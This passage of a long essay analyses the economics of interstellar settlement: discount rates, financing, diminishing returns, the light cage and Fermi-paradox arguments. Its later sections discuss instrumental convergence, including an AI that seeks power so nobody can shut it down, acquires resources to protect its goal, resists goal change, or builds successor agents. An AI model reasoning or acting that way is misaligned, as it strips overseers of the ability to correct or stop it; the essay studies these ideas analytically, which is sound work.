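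The billionth in the last row is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. The table includes it because valuing the new star's energy the same as energy at home would repeat the mistake of valuing asteroid copper at today's price. An agent that already commands a whole star may have made most of the discoveries it wants, so research done with the next star's energy would be worth less to it. How much less depends on the curvature of its utility function.

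Interest rates may also change greatly before anyone can launch such a probe. Shulman notes that an economy of self-replicating robots might double every few months while the solar system still had unused matter and sunlight. Even if it doubled only once a year, the break-even delay for the 10 kg craft would be about 61 years, too short for a mission to Sirius to pay off, so investors would do better to build at home. That growth could not last, because an economy that started from humanity's present energy use and doubled every year would match the Sun's output in 45 years. The return on building at home would then fall, and other stars would become more attractive.

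After that, rates would depend largely on how patient investors were and how safe their property was. A 2% annual wealth tax, for example, makes even a perfectly patient investor discount by at least 2% a year. Wars and revolutions have a similar effect, though Shulman notes that uncertainty about them can matter less over long periods. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 3% or 0.1%. A payoff 1,000 years away is worth almost nothing today at 3%, but 36.8% of its full amount at 0.1%. The average is 18.4%, the same as at a steady rate of about 0.17%.

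The settlements supply the resources for later hops, so the sender spends nothing on them, but it may not gain much from them either. Suppose stars fill space evenly, each is equally valuable to the sender, probes travel at a tenth of light speed, and results return at light speed. At 3% annual interest, 90% of the value to the sender comes from stars within about 16 light-years. At 0.1%, that distance is about 480 light-years, still a small part of the Galaxy.

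### The financing objection

Ceyssens, Driesen and colleagues (2011), in *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects*, reach the opposite conclusion. They assume $1 trillion for a basic probe and $20 trillion for a modest colony ship, both moving at around a tenth of light speed. If capital cost just 1% a year, a project would have to return about 21,000 times the investment to break even after 1,000 years. They see no plausible source for that money. The missions they consider are one-way, and only signals can come back until settlers have built a second civilisation, which could take centuries after arrival.

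Selling tickets to the settlers does not solve the problem either. Ceyssens and colleagues expect several centuries of scouting and technical work before many people would buy one, so someone would still have to finance that work. They object to interstellar travel as a business but still want it to happen, and they propose a charitable fund that invests most of its donations. With $3 billion a year in donations and a return of 1.7% above inflation, the fund would reach $1 trillion in 110 years. With $300 million a year, it would take 245 years.

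They disagree with Shulman about the economy that launches the probe and what the probe can do when it arrives. Compound interest doesn't explain the disagreement. It adds a factor of 21,000, but a star's yearly output is more than 10¹⁸ times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg probe. At their 1% rate, that probe could take over 4,000 years to deliver its first benefit and still break even in energy.

Ceyssens and colleagues assume that world output levels off at perhaps two to five times its present size and that there is no massive colonisation of the solar system. They acknowledge that an interstellar mission would become trivial to finance if growth continued exponentially. Shulman starts with a civilisation that already has advanced robotics and is approaching the limits of its home system. A trillion-dollar project would take a negligible share of that civilisation's output, but a sizeable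 share of the output Ceyssens and colleagues assume.

The craft also differ greatly in mass. The trillion-dollar budget allows for launching about 100,000 tonnes into orbit, ten million times the mass of the 10 kg craft. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the kinetic energy of the 10 kg craft would cost about $126 million. But energy is a poor measure of what a first mission would cost humanity today, because nobody can buy a 10 kg machine that builds an industry from an asteroid. Developing one might take far more resources than launching it. Once it existed, though, the next would need only matter, energy and a launcher.

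*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) argues that advanced civilisations would stay compact, and that interstellar expansion is unlikely ever to be cheap unless physics allows a shortcut such as a traversable wormhole. Ćirković does not estimate the cost, but argues that European colonial powers, especially Spain and Portugal, seem on balance to have lost more than they gained, and that costs would rise steeply if someone else already held the target. Those rising costs are a serious problem for an agent with rivals. The colonial record is a weak guide to uncrewed probes sent to empty systems, because the probes need no garrisons and use local material. If "cheap" means a small part of a star's output, Armstrong and Sandberg's figures contradict Ćirković's claim, unless replicators are impossible or enormously heavier than 500 tonnes.

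### Who collects

The agent that pays for the launch also has to receive the benefits. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which the economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1978 and published in 2010, works out how interest would apply to such a venture. The amount depends on which clocks are used, because time passes more slowly on a fast ship. A trip to Sirius at 99% of light speed takes nearly nine years by clocks on the planets but only about 15 months by clocks on board. At 3% a year, interest on the cargo would come to 29% by the planets' clocks and 4% by the ship's.

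Krugman's first theorem is that interest on cargo in transit should be calculated using time measured on the planets, not the ship, because the merchant could have bought a bond at home instead and earned interest over that time. Faster travel therefore reduces the interest cost only by shortening the trip in planetary time. A merchant who sends goods out and brings others back must earn at least (1 + *r*)²ᴺ times the initial outlay, where *r* is the annual interest rate and *N* is the number of years each way. For Sirius at a tenth of light speed and 3% interest, that is about 160 times the outlay. Trade in physical goods would therefore require enormous price differences between the two systems.

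His second theorem is that competition would equalize interest rates on two planets at rest relative to each other. If rates were higher on one planet, merchants could ship goods there, invest the proceeds and ship goods back until the advantage disappeared. Both theorems assume that prices and interest rates are constant and that investors can forecast prices perfectly. The second also assumes that investors can own assets on a planet they may never visit.

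That ownership would be hard to enforce. If settlers at Sirius stopped paying, the lender would find out nearly nine years later, and a ship sent to collect would need another 86 years at a tenth of light speed. Hickman doubts that anyone could hold governments to their debts over such distances, or that traders could share a currency. Countries dispute ownership even close to Earth. A 2015 US law lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids, but EBSCO reports that Russia, Brazil, Belgium and other countries claim that international treaty prohibits this.

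Shulman suggests that very stable artificial intelligences might honour the sender's claim over long periods. A government that did not trust its settlers could instead send machines to gather resources and ship them home without founding a permanent settlement. The government would keep more control, but shipping would be slow or wasteful, a problem that transmitting information avoids. It would also have to ensure that machines capable of industrialising a star system never started working for themselves.

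If the settlers owe the sender nothing, they are a new trading partner for everyone in the home system. Settlement is then a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Each potential funder would rather someone else launched the probe, so it may launch late or never, even if the settlement would make everyone better off. A large government could avoid this problem by taxing the beneficiaries, and people who wanted to emigrate could pay for their own passage.

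The problem is more serious when the cost is high relative to the benefits. Suppose the benefits are a million times the cost and are shared equally among a thousand parties. Each would get back a thousand times the cost even if it paid for the whole launch, so the worst result might be a delay while each waited for the others. If the benefits are only a hundred times the cost, none would pay alone, because each would get back only a tenth of the cost. The first case resembles a small probe launched by a civilisation with a star's energy to spare, while Ceyssens and colleagues describe something closer to the second.

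Some agents don't need a settlement to send anything back, even if it was supposed to. An agent that wants inhabited worlds gets what it wants when the settlement succeeds, even if the settlers never send a message. The archive-keeper benefits as soon as the second copy of its archive is safely in place. Both agents still need the probe to work and the settlers to want what the sender wanted.

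## When diminishing returns stop expansion and when they slow it

The archive-keeper gains almost nothing from a fourth star, but it may also give up almost nothing by sending a probe to settle one. Diminishing returns lower the value of the resources an agent uses to expand as well as the value of those it gains. They stop expansion only where something keeps the value of the resources used from falling along with the value of those gained.

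### Paying for stars with starlight

Suppose an agent uses the energy of n stars and values energy along one of the utility curves described earlier, with curvature η. One more star adds about n^(−η) to its utility each year. To launch a probe, the agent gives up a fraction ε of one star's output for one year, which costs it about ε · n^(−η). If the probe is sure to work and the delay is short, a single year of the new star's output repays the launch when

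n^(−η) > ε · n^(−η).

The factor n^(−η) cancels, which leaves ε < 1. Under this condition, the agent ends up with more energy than it started with, which it prefers as long as its utility keeps rising with energy.

The most energy-intensive launch in the earlier break-even table, a 500-tonne replicator with fission braking, takes 5.7 × 10²¹ joules, or about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of what the Sun emits in a year. To an agent with η = 2 and a billion stars, another star is worth only 10⁻¹⁸ of what it would be worth at the margin to an agent with one. The value of the launch energy shrinks by the same factor, to 5 × 10⁻³¹ on the same scale. The new star's first year of output is therefore worth two trillion times as much as the launch energy, the same ratio as for an agent with a linear goal.

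The cancellation is less exact when the new star is a large addition. Going from one star to two at η = 2 adds 0.5 to utility, where a straight line would add 1, so the agent should count only half of the second star's output. Curvature can't justify counting only a billionth of it, as in the last row of the break-even table. An agent that has already made most of the discoveries it wants has less use for energy both at home and at a new star. A discount as steep as a billionth would have to come from the difficulty of sending anything useful back.

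This creates a problem for Vallstrom, who expects no Type III civilisations if returns diminish consistently. Logarithmic returns meet his strict definition, yet an agent with logarithmic utility would keep using a little energy to gain a lot more until it ran out of stars. His explanation depends mostly on a second premise, that cooperative societies would need a good reason to build anything with so large an impact. That reluctance counts against expansion separately from the energy expansion uses.

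### Having enough, or paying in something else

If an agent's utility is completely flat beyond some number of stars, another star adds no utility and spending energy on a probe loses none. The agent is therefore indifferent to expanding, and any other consideration, however slight, decides whether it does. A curve that turns downwards gives a firmer reason to stop. Vallstrom notes that introductory economics texts often illustrate diminishing utility with quadratics such as 4x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 20. If x counts stars, an agent with that curve would refuse a 21st star even if acquiring it took no resources, because its utility would fall from 40 to 39.9.

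An agent with η = 2 never reaches such a point. With a billion stars, it has all but a billionth of the utility it could ever gain beyond its first star, but it would still spend energy to double its holdings because that would gain it half of the remaining billionth.

The result changes if each star also has a cost that stays the same however rich the agent becomes. Let κ be this yearly cost divided by the yearly value of a marginal star to an agent with only one. The agent stops expanding when n^(−η) falls to κ, at n = κ^(−1/η) stars.

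| Curvature η | Stars held if κ is a millionth | Stars held if κ is a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5 (square root) | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 million |

Some of these limits exceed the number of stars in the Galaxy, and one exceeds the number in the reachable universe, so the agent might never reach them. At η = 2, though, even a tiny fixed cost confines the agent to a small part of the Galaxy.

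Conflict could cause a loss of this kind, because a war can destroy things that energy cannot replace. So could an agent losing control of its own machines. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, since a mutated line might destroy the homeworld or turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, thinks they exaggerate the risk. Probes would need to copy themselves about 100 billion times to fill the Galaxy. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Wiley estimates that if engineers did no better than biology, the risk for the whole Galaxy would be a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. He expects designers to do far better by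 building in checks that disable any faulty copy.

His comparison covers how often copying goes wrong, but the decision also depends on how much the agent could lose. An agent with linear utility would accept a one in 100,000 chance of losing its home star in return for the Galaxy. If η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so the agent would refuse any added chance of losing everything. But staying at home also carries some chance of losing everything, since disasters happen there too.

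An agent may also value stars that nobody has touched. If it values each one equally, the table above applies, with κ as the value of leaving a star alone. But the returns on wilderness may also diminish. Suppose the agent gets ln x from x settled stars and w · ln(N − x) from the unsettled stars in a galaxy of N stars. Its best choice is to settle N/(1 + w) stars. If it weights the two equally (w = 1), it settles half the Galaxy. If it gives wilderness a thousand times the weight, it still settles about 100 million stars. Vallstrom suggests that old societies avoid building on a galactic scale because of the environmental impact. An agent with these logarithmic values would settle only one star if its weight on wilderness were about 100 billion.

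### Staking half a star

Curvature also matters when the agent has to risk a large part of what it owns, as in the earlier gamble, where an agent stakes half of its only star's output on winning the whole Galaxy. The lowest acceptable chance of winning is the p that makes the gamble exactly as good as keeping the star:

p · u(10¹¹) + (1 − p) · u(½) = u(1).

Rearranging gives

p = [u(1) − u(½)] / [u(10¹¹) − u(½)],

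which is the loss if the gamble fails, divided by the whole difference between winning and losing. Since u(1) = 0, the thresholds given earlier follow directly:

- Linear: 0.5 / (10¹¹ − 0.5) = 5 × 10⁻¹², or one in 200 billion.
- Logarithmic: ln 2 / (ln 10¹¹ + ln 2) = 0.693 / (25.328 + 0.693) = 2.7%.
- η = 2: losing half the star takes utility from 0 to −1, and winning takes it to 1 − 10⁻¹¹, so p = 1 / (2 − 10⁻¹¹), a hair above 50%.

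The same formula applies to an ordinary launch, in which the agent risks 5 × 10⁻¹³ of a year's starlight to gain a second star. The last column includes only one year of the second star's output.

| Curvature η | Lowest acceptable chance: half a star for the Galaxy | Lowest acceptable chance: one probe for a second star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 (square root) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
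| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.7% | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 | 50% | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

The thresholds at η = 0 and η = 2 differ by a factor of 100 billion for the large gamble, but only by a factor of two for the single probe, because so small a loss barely changes the agent's marginal utility. An agent that can settle the Galaxy one probe at a time, risking few resources on each, never has to take the large gamble. It faces that choice only when it cannot acquire the Galaxy in parts, as in an all-out war for it.

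### Gains that arrive when the agent is richer

The marginal test treats the agent as equally rich when it pays and when it gains. An agent that launches many probes may have hundreds of stars by the time any one of them pays off, and a joule will then be worth less to it than the joule it spent. Growth economists handle this with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

required return = δ + η · g,

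where δ is the pure discount rate, meaning impatience alone, and g is the yearly growth rate of the agent's resources. After T years of growth, holdings are e^(gT) times as large, so marginal utility has fallen by a factor of e^(ηgT). Impatience takes off another factor of e^(δT). An investment must grow by both factors together to be worth making.

With a discount rate of 0.1%, η = 2 and resources that grow by 2% a year, the agent requires a return of 4.1% a year. Over 1,000 years that compounds to a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷, but a new star's yearly output is only two trillion times the launch energy. If 2% growth could last forever, an agent with these preferences would never launch a probe that took 1,000 years to produce a return.

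Settlement can't keep growing exponentially in space. Vallstrom explains why with stars arranged along a line. The starting star has an empty neighbour on each side, but every star settled after it has only one, because its other neighbour is already taken. The settled region therefore grows by two stars per step, however many probes each star builds. After 38 steps it contains 77 stars, whereas the 38 generations of doubling described earlier gave 275 billion probes. In three dimensions, with one star for each cube a step wide, 38 steps outwards reach about 230,000 stars.

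Vallstrom also points out that exponential settlement would let an agent quickly solve a problem that computer scientists class as infeasible, which he takes as a sign that such settlement is absurd. To try every setting of a bank of switches, the agent could split the problem between two new colonies, one taking the settings with the first switch on and the other taking those with it off. Each colony could then split its half in the same way using the next switch, so each extra switch would need only one more generation of colonies.

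In uniform space, a frontier that moves at constant speed encloses a volume that grows as t³, where t is the time since expansion began. The yearly growth rate is 3t²/t³ = 3/t, which doesn't depend on the speed of the probes or the density of the stars. A constant speed is a reasonable approximation for a fleet that builds new probes quickly. In a settlement plan computed by Vallstrom's program under conditions meant to resemble the Milky Way, the route to the last star was less than 1% longer than a straight line.

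The next table uses 3/t as the growth rate in the Ramsey rule, with a discount rate of 0.1%. The last column shows the longest an agent with η = 2 would wait for a year of a new star's output in return for the 500-tonne replicator. This calculation accounts for the fall in the required return during the wait.

| Years since expansion began | Growth per year | Required return, η = 1 | Required return, η = 2 | Longest acceptable delay, η = 2 |
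|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 4,900 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 12,700 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.16% | 21,500 years |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.1003% | 0.1006% | 28,200 years |

An agent with linear utility and the same discount rate would accept about 28,400 years at any stage. Curvature therefore makes an agent much choosier in the first centuries but hardly affects it after a million years. Once the frontier extends beyond the thickness of the Galaxy's disc, holdings grow only as the square of time, so their growth rate is 2/t and curvature matters even less.

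These figures assume that the whole civilisation pools its resources and everyone gets richer as the frontier advances. Distance makes that unlikely. A frontier moving at a tenth of light speed is 1,000 light-years from home after 10,000 years, and anything sent back takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive.

If each colony consumes only its own star's output, settling new stars doesn't make existing colonies richer. For a colony that already uses all its star's light, consumption growth, g, is zero, so the required return is the 0.1% discount rate whatever the curvature of its utility function. But the founders supply the resources and the settlers get the gains. Unless the settlers send something back, founders have a reason to launch only if they care about the settlers. Founders who want as many good lives as possible have a linear goal, so they would give up half a trillionth of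 a year's starlight as readily for the millionth colony as for the first.

### McInnes's light cage

In 2002 Colin McInnes used the same geometry to argue that expanding civilisations run into trouble early. As Wiley describes the model, a civilisation's population grows by 1% a year, and its territory expands just fast enough to keep the population density constant. The volume has to grow by 1% a year, so the radius grows by a third of 1%. As the sphere gets larger, its edge has to move faster, and at a radius of

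R = 3c / r,

where r is the growth rate, the edge has to move at the speed of light. For 1% growth that radius is 300 light-years, and a civilisation that starts from a sphere the size of Earth gets there in 8,000 years. McInnes called this boundary the light cage. Beyond it the territory cannot keep up, crowding increases, and he expected society to collapse unless it had slowed its growth. The survivors might lack the resources to try again, which would explain why nobody has reached us.

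Slower ships make the cage smaller. Wiley thinks 5% of light speed is more realistic, allowing for the time colonies take to build their own ships. The cage then has a radius of 15 light-years, contains 52 stars and fills up after 7,000 years. At 1% of light speed, the radius is 3 light-years and the cage contains no other stars.

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) traces the idea, which is older than its name, to the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner. In 1975, when the human population was growing by 2% a year, he calculated a limit of about 160 light-years, which we would reach around the year 2500. With more recent growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23%, Mullan and Haqq-Misra get a limit of 230 to 330 light-years, reached between 2900 and 3400. They also note that many forecasts predict population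 growth will fall towards zero, in which case humanity might never reach the limit.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) derive the same radius from energy demand. They start with humanity's present energy consumption and ask when, as it grows, it would exceed the Sun's output, and then the combined output of every star that a frontier moving at light speed could reach. The times below follow from their coefficients.

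| Growth in demand per year | Demand matches the Sun's output after | Limiting radius | Demand reaches the light-speed limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,060 years | 300 light-years | 4,360 years |
| 3% | 1,020 years | 100 light-years | 1,340 years |
| 10% | 306 years | 30 light-years | 367 years |
| 15% | 204 years | 20 light-years | 237 years |

The highest rate, 15% a year, is the growth they find in AI's electricity demand over the last five years. If demand kept growing at that pace, all the stars within 20 light-years would support only 33 more years of growth after demand had used up the Sun's output. At 1% a year, their limit comes thousands of years sooner than McInnes's. His calculation keeps the density constant from an Earth-sized sphere outwards, which in effect treats the empty space between stars as equally habitable. Their calculation is a better guide to when the limit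 would be reached because it counts only starlight.

The light cage limits how long resources can keep pace with compound growth, but it doesn't limit how far settlement can go. If the frontier moves at full speed from the start, the territory's growth rate after t years is 3/t, which drops below 1% a year after 300 years, whatever the speed. The territory keeps growing after that, but more slowly. A civilisation with a stable population would have more resources for everyone, provided it could share them. The growth limit alone doesn't explain an empty sky, so McInnes's explanation also depends on the collapse.

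According to Wiley, McInnes conceded that a civilisation might avoid collapse if its colonies levelled off their growth when local resources ran short, while those at the frontier continued to grow. Settlers could then fill the Galaxy in a few million years. McInnes doubted that this could go on indefinitely, and cited Landis's model, in which colonies that choose not to expand eventually hem in those that do. Wiley replies that the barrier opens whenever one of the colonies in it dies out or decides to expand. He also doubts that a collapse in one system would spread, because star systems have so little contact with each other.

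Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, make the same point more forcefully. They accept that exponential growth soon reaches physical limits, but they see no reason why it should end in permanent collapse rather than slow down. Nor do they see why a collapse would prevent anyone from launching another ship for millions of years, or why it would happen to every colony of every species. McInnes's collapse depends on a shared economy, but Wright and colleagues expect colonies separated by years of light travel to behave more or less independently. They compare the colonies to the tribes that first walked out of Africa, whose number could keep growing as long as there was empty land, even if many tribes lived unsustainably.

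Wright and colleagues also reject the assumption that crowding drives settlement. Ships could hardly carry enough people to relieve it, since a population of ten billion growing by 1% a year adds 100 million people in the first year. People might leave for many other reasons, and a few departures would be enough for settlement to spread. They calculate that settlers would fill the Galaxy within a billion years even if each colony launched one ship every 10,000 years, at about the speed of today's interplanetary probes.

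*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes a similar objection. It classes the light cage as a model of population pressure, whereas self-replicating probes explore whether or not the home population is short of room. The paper is right about the motive for exploring, but it also describes the probes' spread as an exponential search limited only by the resources available. Vallstrom's line of stars shows why the search could not stay exponential for long.

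Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, defend a looser version of McInnes's idea. They propose that fast-growing civilisations either collapse or slow down, and that the slow ones may be able to travel between stars but not have reached us yet. However, slow population growth does not imply slow settlement. By Wright and colleagues' figures, colonies with no population growth could fill the Galaxy in a tenth of its age or less, so Haqq-Misra and Baum's argument works only if colonies launch hardly any ships.

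In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, Gros drops the assumption that colonies inherit their founders' wish to expand. If only the original civilisation keeps launching, the number of colonies grows in proportion to time, so one launch a century produces 10,000 colonies in a million years, a tiny fraction of the Galaxy. Gros points out that human societies, including past colonies, have changed character considerably within a few thousand years, so colonies might lose interest in expanding. Diminishing returns to energy would not by themselves make them lose interest, because a colony that commands a whole star can supply the energy for the next probe as easily as its founders did.

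## Would an agent with a satiable goal still expand?

A goal is satiable when a finite amount of resources achieves it fully or almost fully. The archive-keeper's goal is satiable, since with three copies the chance of losing the archive is already only one in a million. The archive-keeper has more than enough energy to expand to a fourth star, but it needs a reason to do so. The usual reason is that more resources help with almost any goal, including keeping what one already has.

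### Resources as a means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for many purposes. His best-known example is an AI that turns as much matter as it can into paperclips. That goal is linear, meaning each extra paperclip counts as much as the last, so the AI would want more stars even if it could use them only to make paperclips.

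Marvin Minsky offered a better test when he speculated that an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers that search for a proof. One proof would satisfy the goal, but until the AI finds it, more computers improve its chances.

Even after finding a proof, the AI could find uses for more resources. A disaster might destroy the proof, so the AI could store copies in distant places. The proof might contain a mistake, so the AI could build more computers and check again. Someone might shut the AI down before it finished checking, so it could try to become too powerful for anyone to stop. An agent with almost any satiable goal would have similar reasons to protect what it has achieved, make sure it has succeeded, and grow stronger than its rivals. Whether these reasons justify crossing the Galaxy depends on how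 much each additional star helps.

### When an agent leaves a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the thesis into a mathematical model. The universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state, and the agent starts with a pool of resources. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent divides its resources among the regions, and may hold some back.
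2. In each region, it picks an action that the resources allocated there make possible. Doing nothing is always possible.
3. The action changes the state of the region, and may use up or produce resources.
4. Whatever the agent has kept or gained becomes its pool for the next step.

When the agent stops, its utility is

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where *sᵢ* is the final state of region *i*. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total. Resources can include technology, and the model can represent a distant star as a region that the agent can't affect until it has acquired a probe.

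An agent is indifferent to a region if *Uᵢ* is the same whatever happens there. An agent that cares only about events in the solar system, for example, is indifferent to Sirius. It might still want to use Sirius for the sake of the solar system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that may need resources to carry out, but gives them all back and yields something extra. They prove three results:

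- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- If those extra resources also let the agent achieve more in other regions than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- Every best plan also does so if the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

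With a surplus alone, the agent therefore loses nothing by stripping a region, but it has to do so only if more resources would raise its utility. If it can fully achieve its goal without Sirius, no plan can do better, so some of its best plans use Sirius and others leave it alone. A completely flat utility curve produced the same indifference earlier.

The paper's own example also depends on the agent having a use for more resources. In the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least *m* zeros, the agent always has a use for the energy, so it burns every bit in a region it doesn't care about, except perhaps one. Suppose the unwanted region has 1,000 bits, the regions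 it cares about contain only ten zeros, and the agent starts with no energy. It burns ten bits to flip the ten zeros, and then gains nothing by burning the other 990.

The model's treatment of resource use and delay favours expansion. A "cheap lunch" has to return everything it uses at every step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later, but solar panels fit the definition only if a single step is long enough to include that return. For a probe to Sirius, a step would have to last more than a century. The model also has no penalty for waiting, because only the final state counts.

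Every action in the model also has a predictable result, so no colony can fail by chance and no agent can be mistaken about whether it has succeeded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system, which can't examine every possible plan, might not find the one a perfect maximiser would choose. To test whether an agent would expand for protection or certainty, we need a calculation that includes chance.

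### How many backups are worth having

Suppose the goal succeeds if at least one of *n* colonies survives, and each survives with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the *n*th colony adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to it. If a colony costs a fraction *c* of what success is worth, the agent should stop at

n = 1 + ln(p/c) / (−ln(1 − p)),

rounded down. The kinetic energy of the 10 kg craft described earlier is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's yearly output. This is also the value of *c* if success is worth as much to the agent as a year of sunlight. The table compares this craft with the 500-tonne replicator, and then with the same craft when success is worth a million times as much.

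| Chance that a colony survives | 10 kg craft (c = 4 × 10⁻¹⁹) | 500-tonne replicator (c = 5 × 10⁻¹³) | 10 kg craft, success worth a million times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 50% | 61 | 40 | 81 |
| 1% | about 3,760 | about 2,360 | about 5,130 |
| 1 in a million | 28.5 million | 14.5 million | 42.4 million |
| 1 in a billion | 21.6 billion | 7.6 billion | 35.5 billion |

If each colony has a 50% chance of success, the agent stops at 61 colonies, which would fit within about 17 light-years of home. If the chance is 1%, it stops at about 3,760, within about 67 light-years. Making success a million times more valuable adds only 20 colonies in the 50% case, because each new colony halves the remaining risk.

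Insurance could justify settling a large part of the Galaxy only in the last row, where each colony has almost no chance of surviving. Even then, the agent would do better to make its colonies sturdier. The 21.6 billion light craft would take resources worth about 9 × 10⁻⁹ of the value of success. If heavy replicators raised the odds of survival to 50%, 40 of them would take about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is about 400 times less.

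The formula also assumes that nobody replaces a lost colony. Suppose each colony has a 1% chance of dying out in any thousand years. Without replacements, almost certainly none would last a billion years, however many the agent had founded. But if survivors replaced the losses every thousand years, the chance that eleven colonies would all die out in the same thousand years, at any point in the billion, would be only about 10⁻¹⁶. Maintaining a twelfth would take about 10,000 replacements over the billion years, at a total cost of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and would remove a risk of less than 10⁻¹⁶.

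These stopping points assume the agent has another use for its energy. An archive-keeper with no other use for it would launch a 62nd probe too, unless each launch brought some loss that didn't shrink as the agent grew richer.

### Shared risks, rivals and doubt

Expansion itself could cause such a loss. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* argues that anyone who discovered one colony would probably learn where the others were, so an empire of 100 planets would be 100 times as easy to find as a single planet. Suppose each colony adds a one-in-a-million chance that an enemy finds and destroys them all. If each colony otherwise has a 50% chance of surviving, an agent should stop at 19, even if launches use no resources. If the added chance is one in a thousand, it should stop at 9.

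Other shared risks don't depend on how many colonies there are. If a design flaw has a 10% chance of killing them all, the chance of success can't exceed 90%, however many copies the agent makes. In the first cost column of the table, the agent would stop at 60 colonies instead of 61. It would do better to try a different design. Distance would also matter if a disaster could sterilise everything within 100 light-years, because all 61 colonies close to home would die but a colony beyond that range could survive.

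A rival can increase the number of stars an agent wants by far more. Suppose an agent with *x* stars defeats a rival with *y* stars with probability x/(x + y). One more star then adds about y/(x + y)² to its chance of winning. If the agent adds a star only when doing so lowers its overall chance of defeat by at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, it would want about 1.6 billion stars to protect itself from a rival that had only one. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that this rival existed, it would still want 1.6 million. If it were certain to face a rival with 10,000 stars, it would want more than the Galaxy contains.

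Each star helps so much here because the formula assumes the agent can use all of them in the same fight. In practice, help from a star 1,000 light-years away would take at least 1,000 years to arrive. An agent that expands to protect itself may also alarm rivals that would otherwise have left it alone. The insurance calculation is a poor guide for an agent that fears an opponent, because an opponent, unlike an accident, can respond to its precautions.

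An agent that doubts whether it has achieved its goal may or may not expand, depending on how quickly it can reduce that doubt. If each independent check halves the remaining chance of a mistake, the calculation is the same as for colonies with even odds, and 61 checks are enough. If the agent has to double its computing power to halve its doubt, it will want about 1.6 billion stars. If doubt falls only with the square root of computing power, as sampling error does with the number of people surveyed, it will want more stars than the Galaxy has.

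The agent may also be unsure what its goal is. Suppose it is almost certain that it only has to preserve an archive, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it should settle as many stars as possible. If settling the whole Galaxy would be worth as much under the second goal as preserving the archive is under the first, each star has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁷. This is 25 times the value the agent gives up for the 10 kg craft. Each star's expected value doesn't fall as the agent acquires more, so a small doubt of this kind is enough to make a satiable agent behave like a linear one.

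An agent could avoid pursuing tiny improvements by accepting any plan that is good enough, a rule the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If 95% certainty were enough, the agent could settle for five colonies, each with even odds of success. But the rule would also allow a plan with five billion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a satisficer could also meet its target by building another powerful agent to pursue it, and that the second agent might not stop at a good enough result.

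### Minds without the urge to expand

Bostrom also holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. If he is right, some advanced agents will have goals that conflict with expansion. An AI might value untouched nature, want to use as few resources as possible, or be designed to care only about the solar system.

An agent with one of these goals might still expand. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an AI that cares only about the solar system will use other stars if they help it protect or improve the solar system. It would leave them alone only if it valued doing so more than what it could gain by using them. Designers who wanted an AI to stay in the solar system would therefore have to give it a reason not to interfere elsewhere, as well as a local goal.

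An agent might also reconsider its goal, as people do when they change religion. Omohundro argues that a capable agent will usually resist such a change, because it judges the change by its present goal and expects to achieve less of that goal afterwards. This argument is strong for an agent with a single fixed utility function, but weaker for one that, like a human, has several aims and revises them in light of each other.

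The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued on different grounds in *Scientific American* in 2024 that artificial minds "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because they will not develop through natural selection, which has favoured survival of the fittest. Civilisations might therefore turn into thinking machines that stay where they are.

In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the earth scientist Craig Walton replies that selection needs only variation, inheritance and a non-random way of favouring some variants over others. Machines that copied themselves across the Galaxy would have all three. They would have to adapt to different materials and energy sources, and light-speed delays would prevent them from keeping every copy the same. Walton concludes that an AI could escape evolution only by not expanding.

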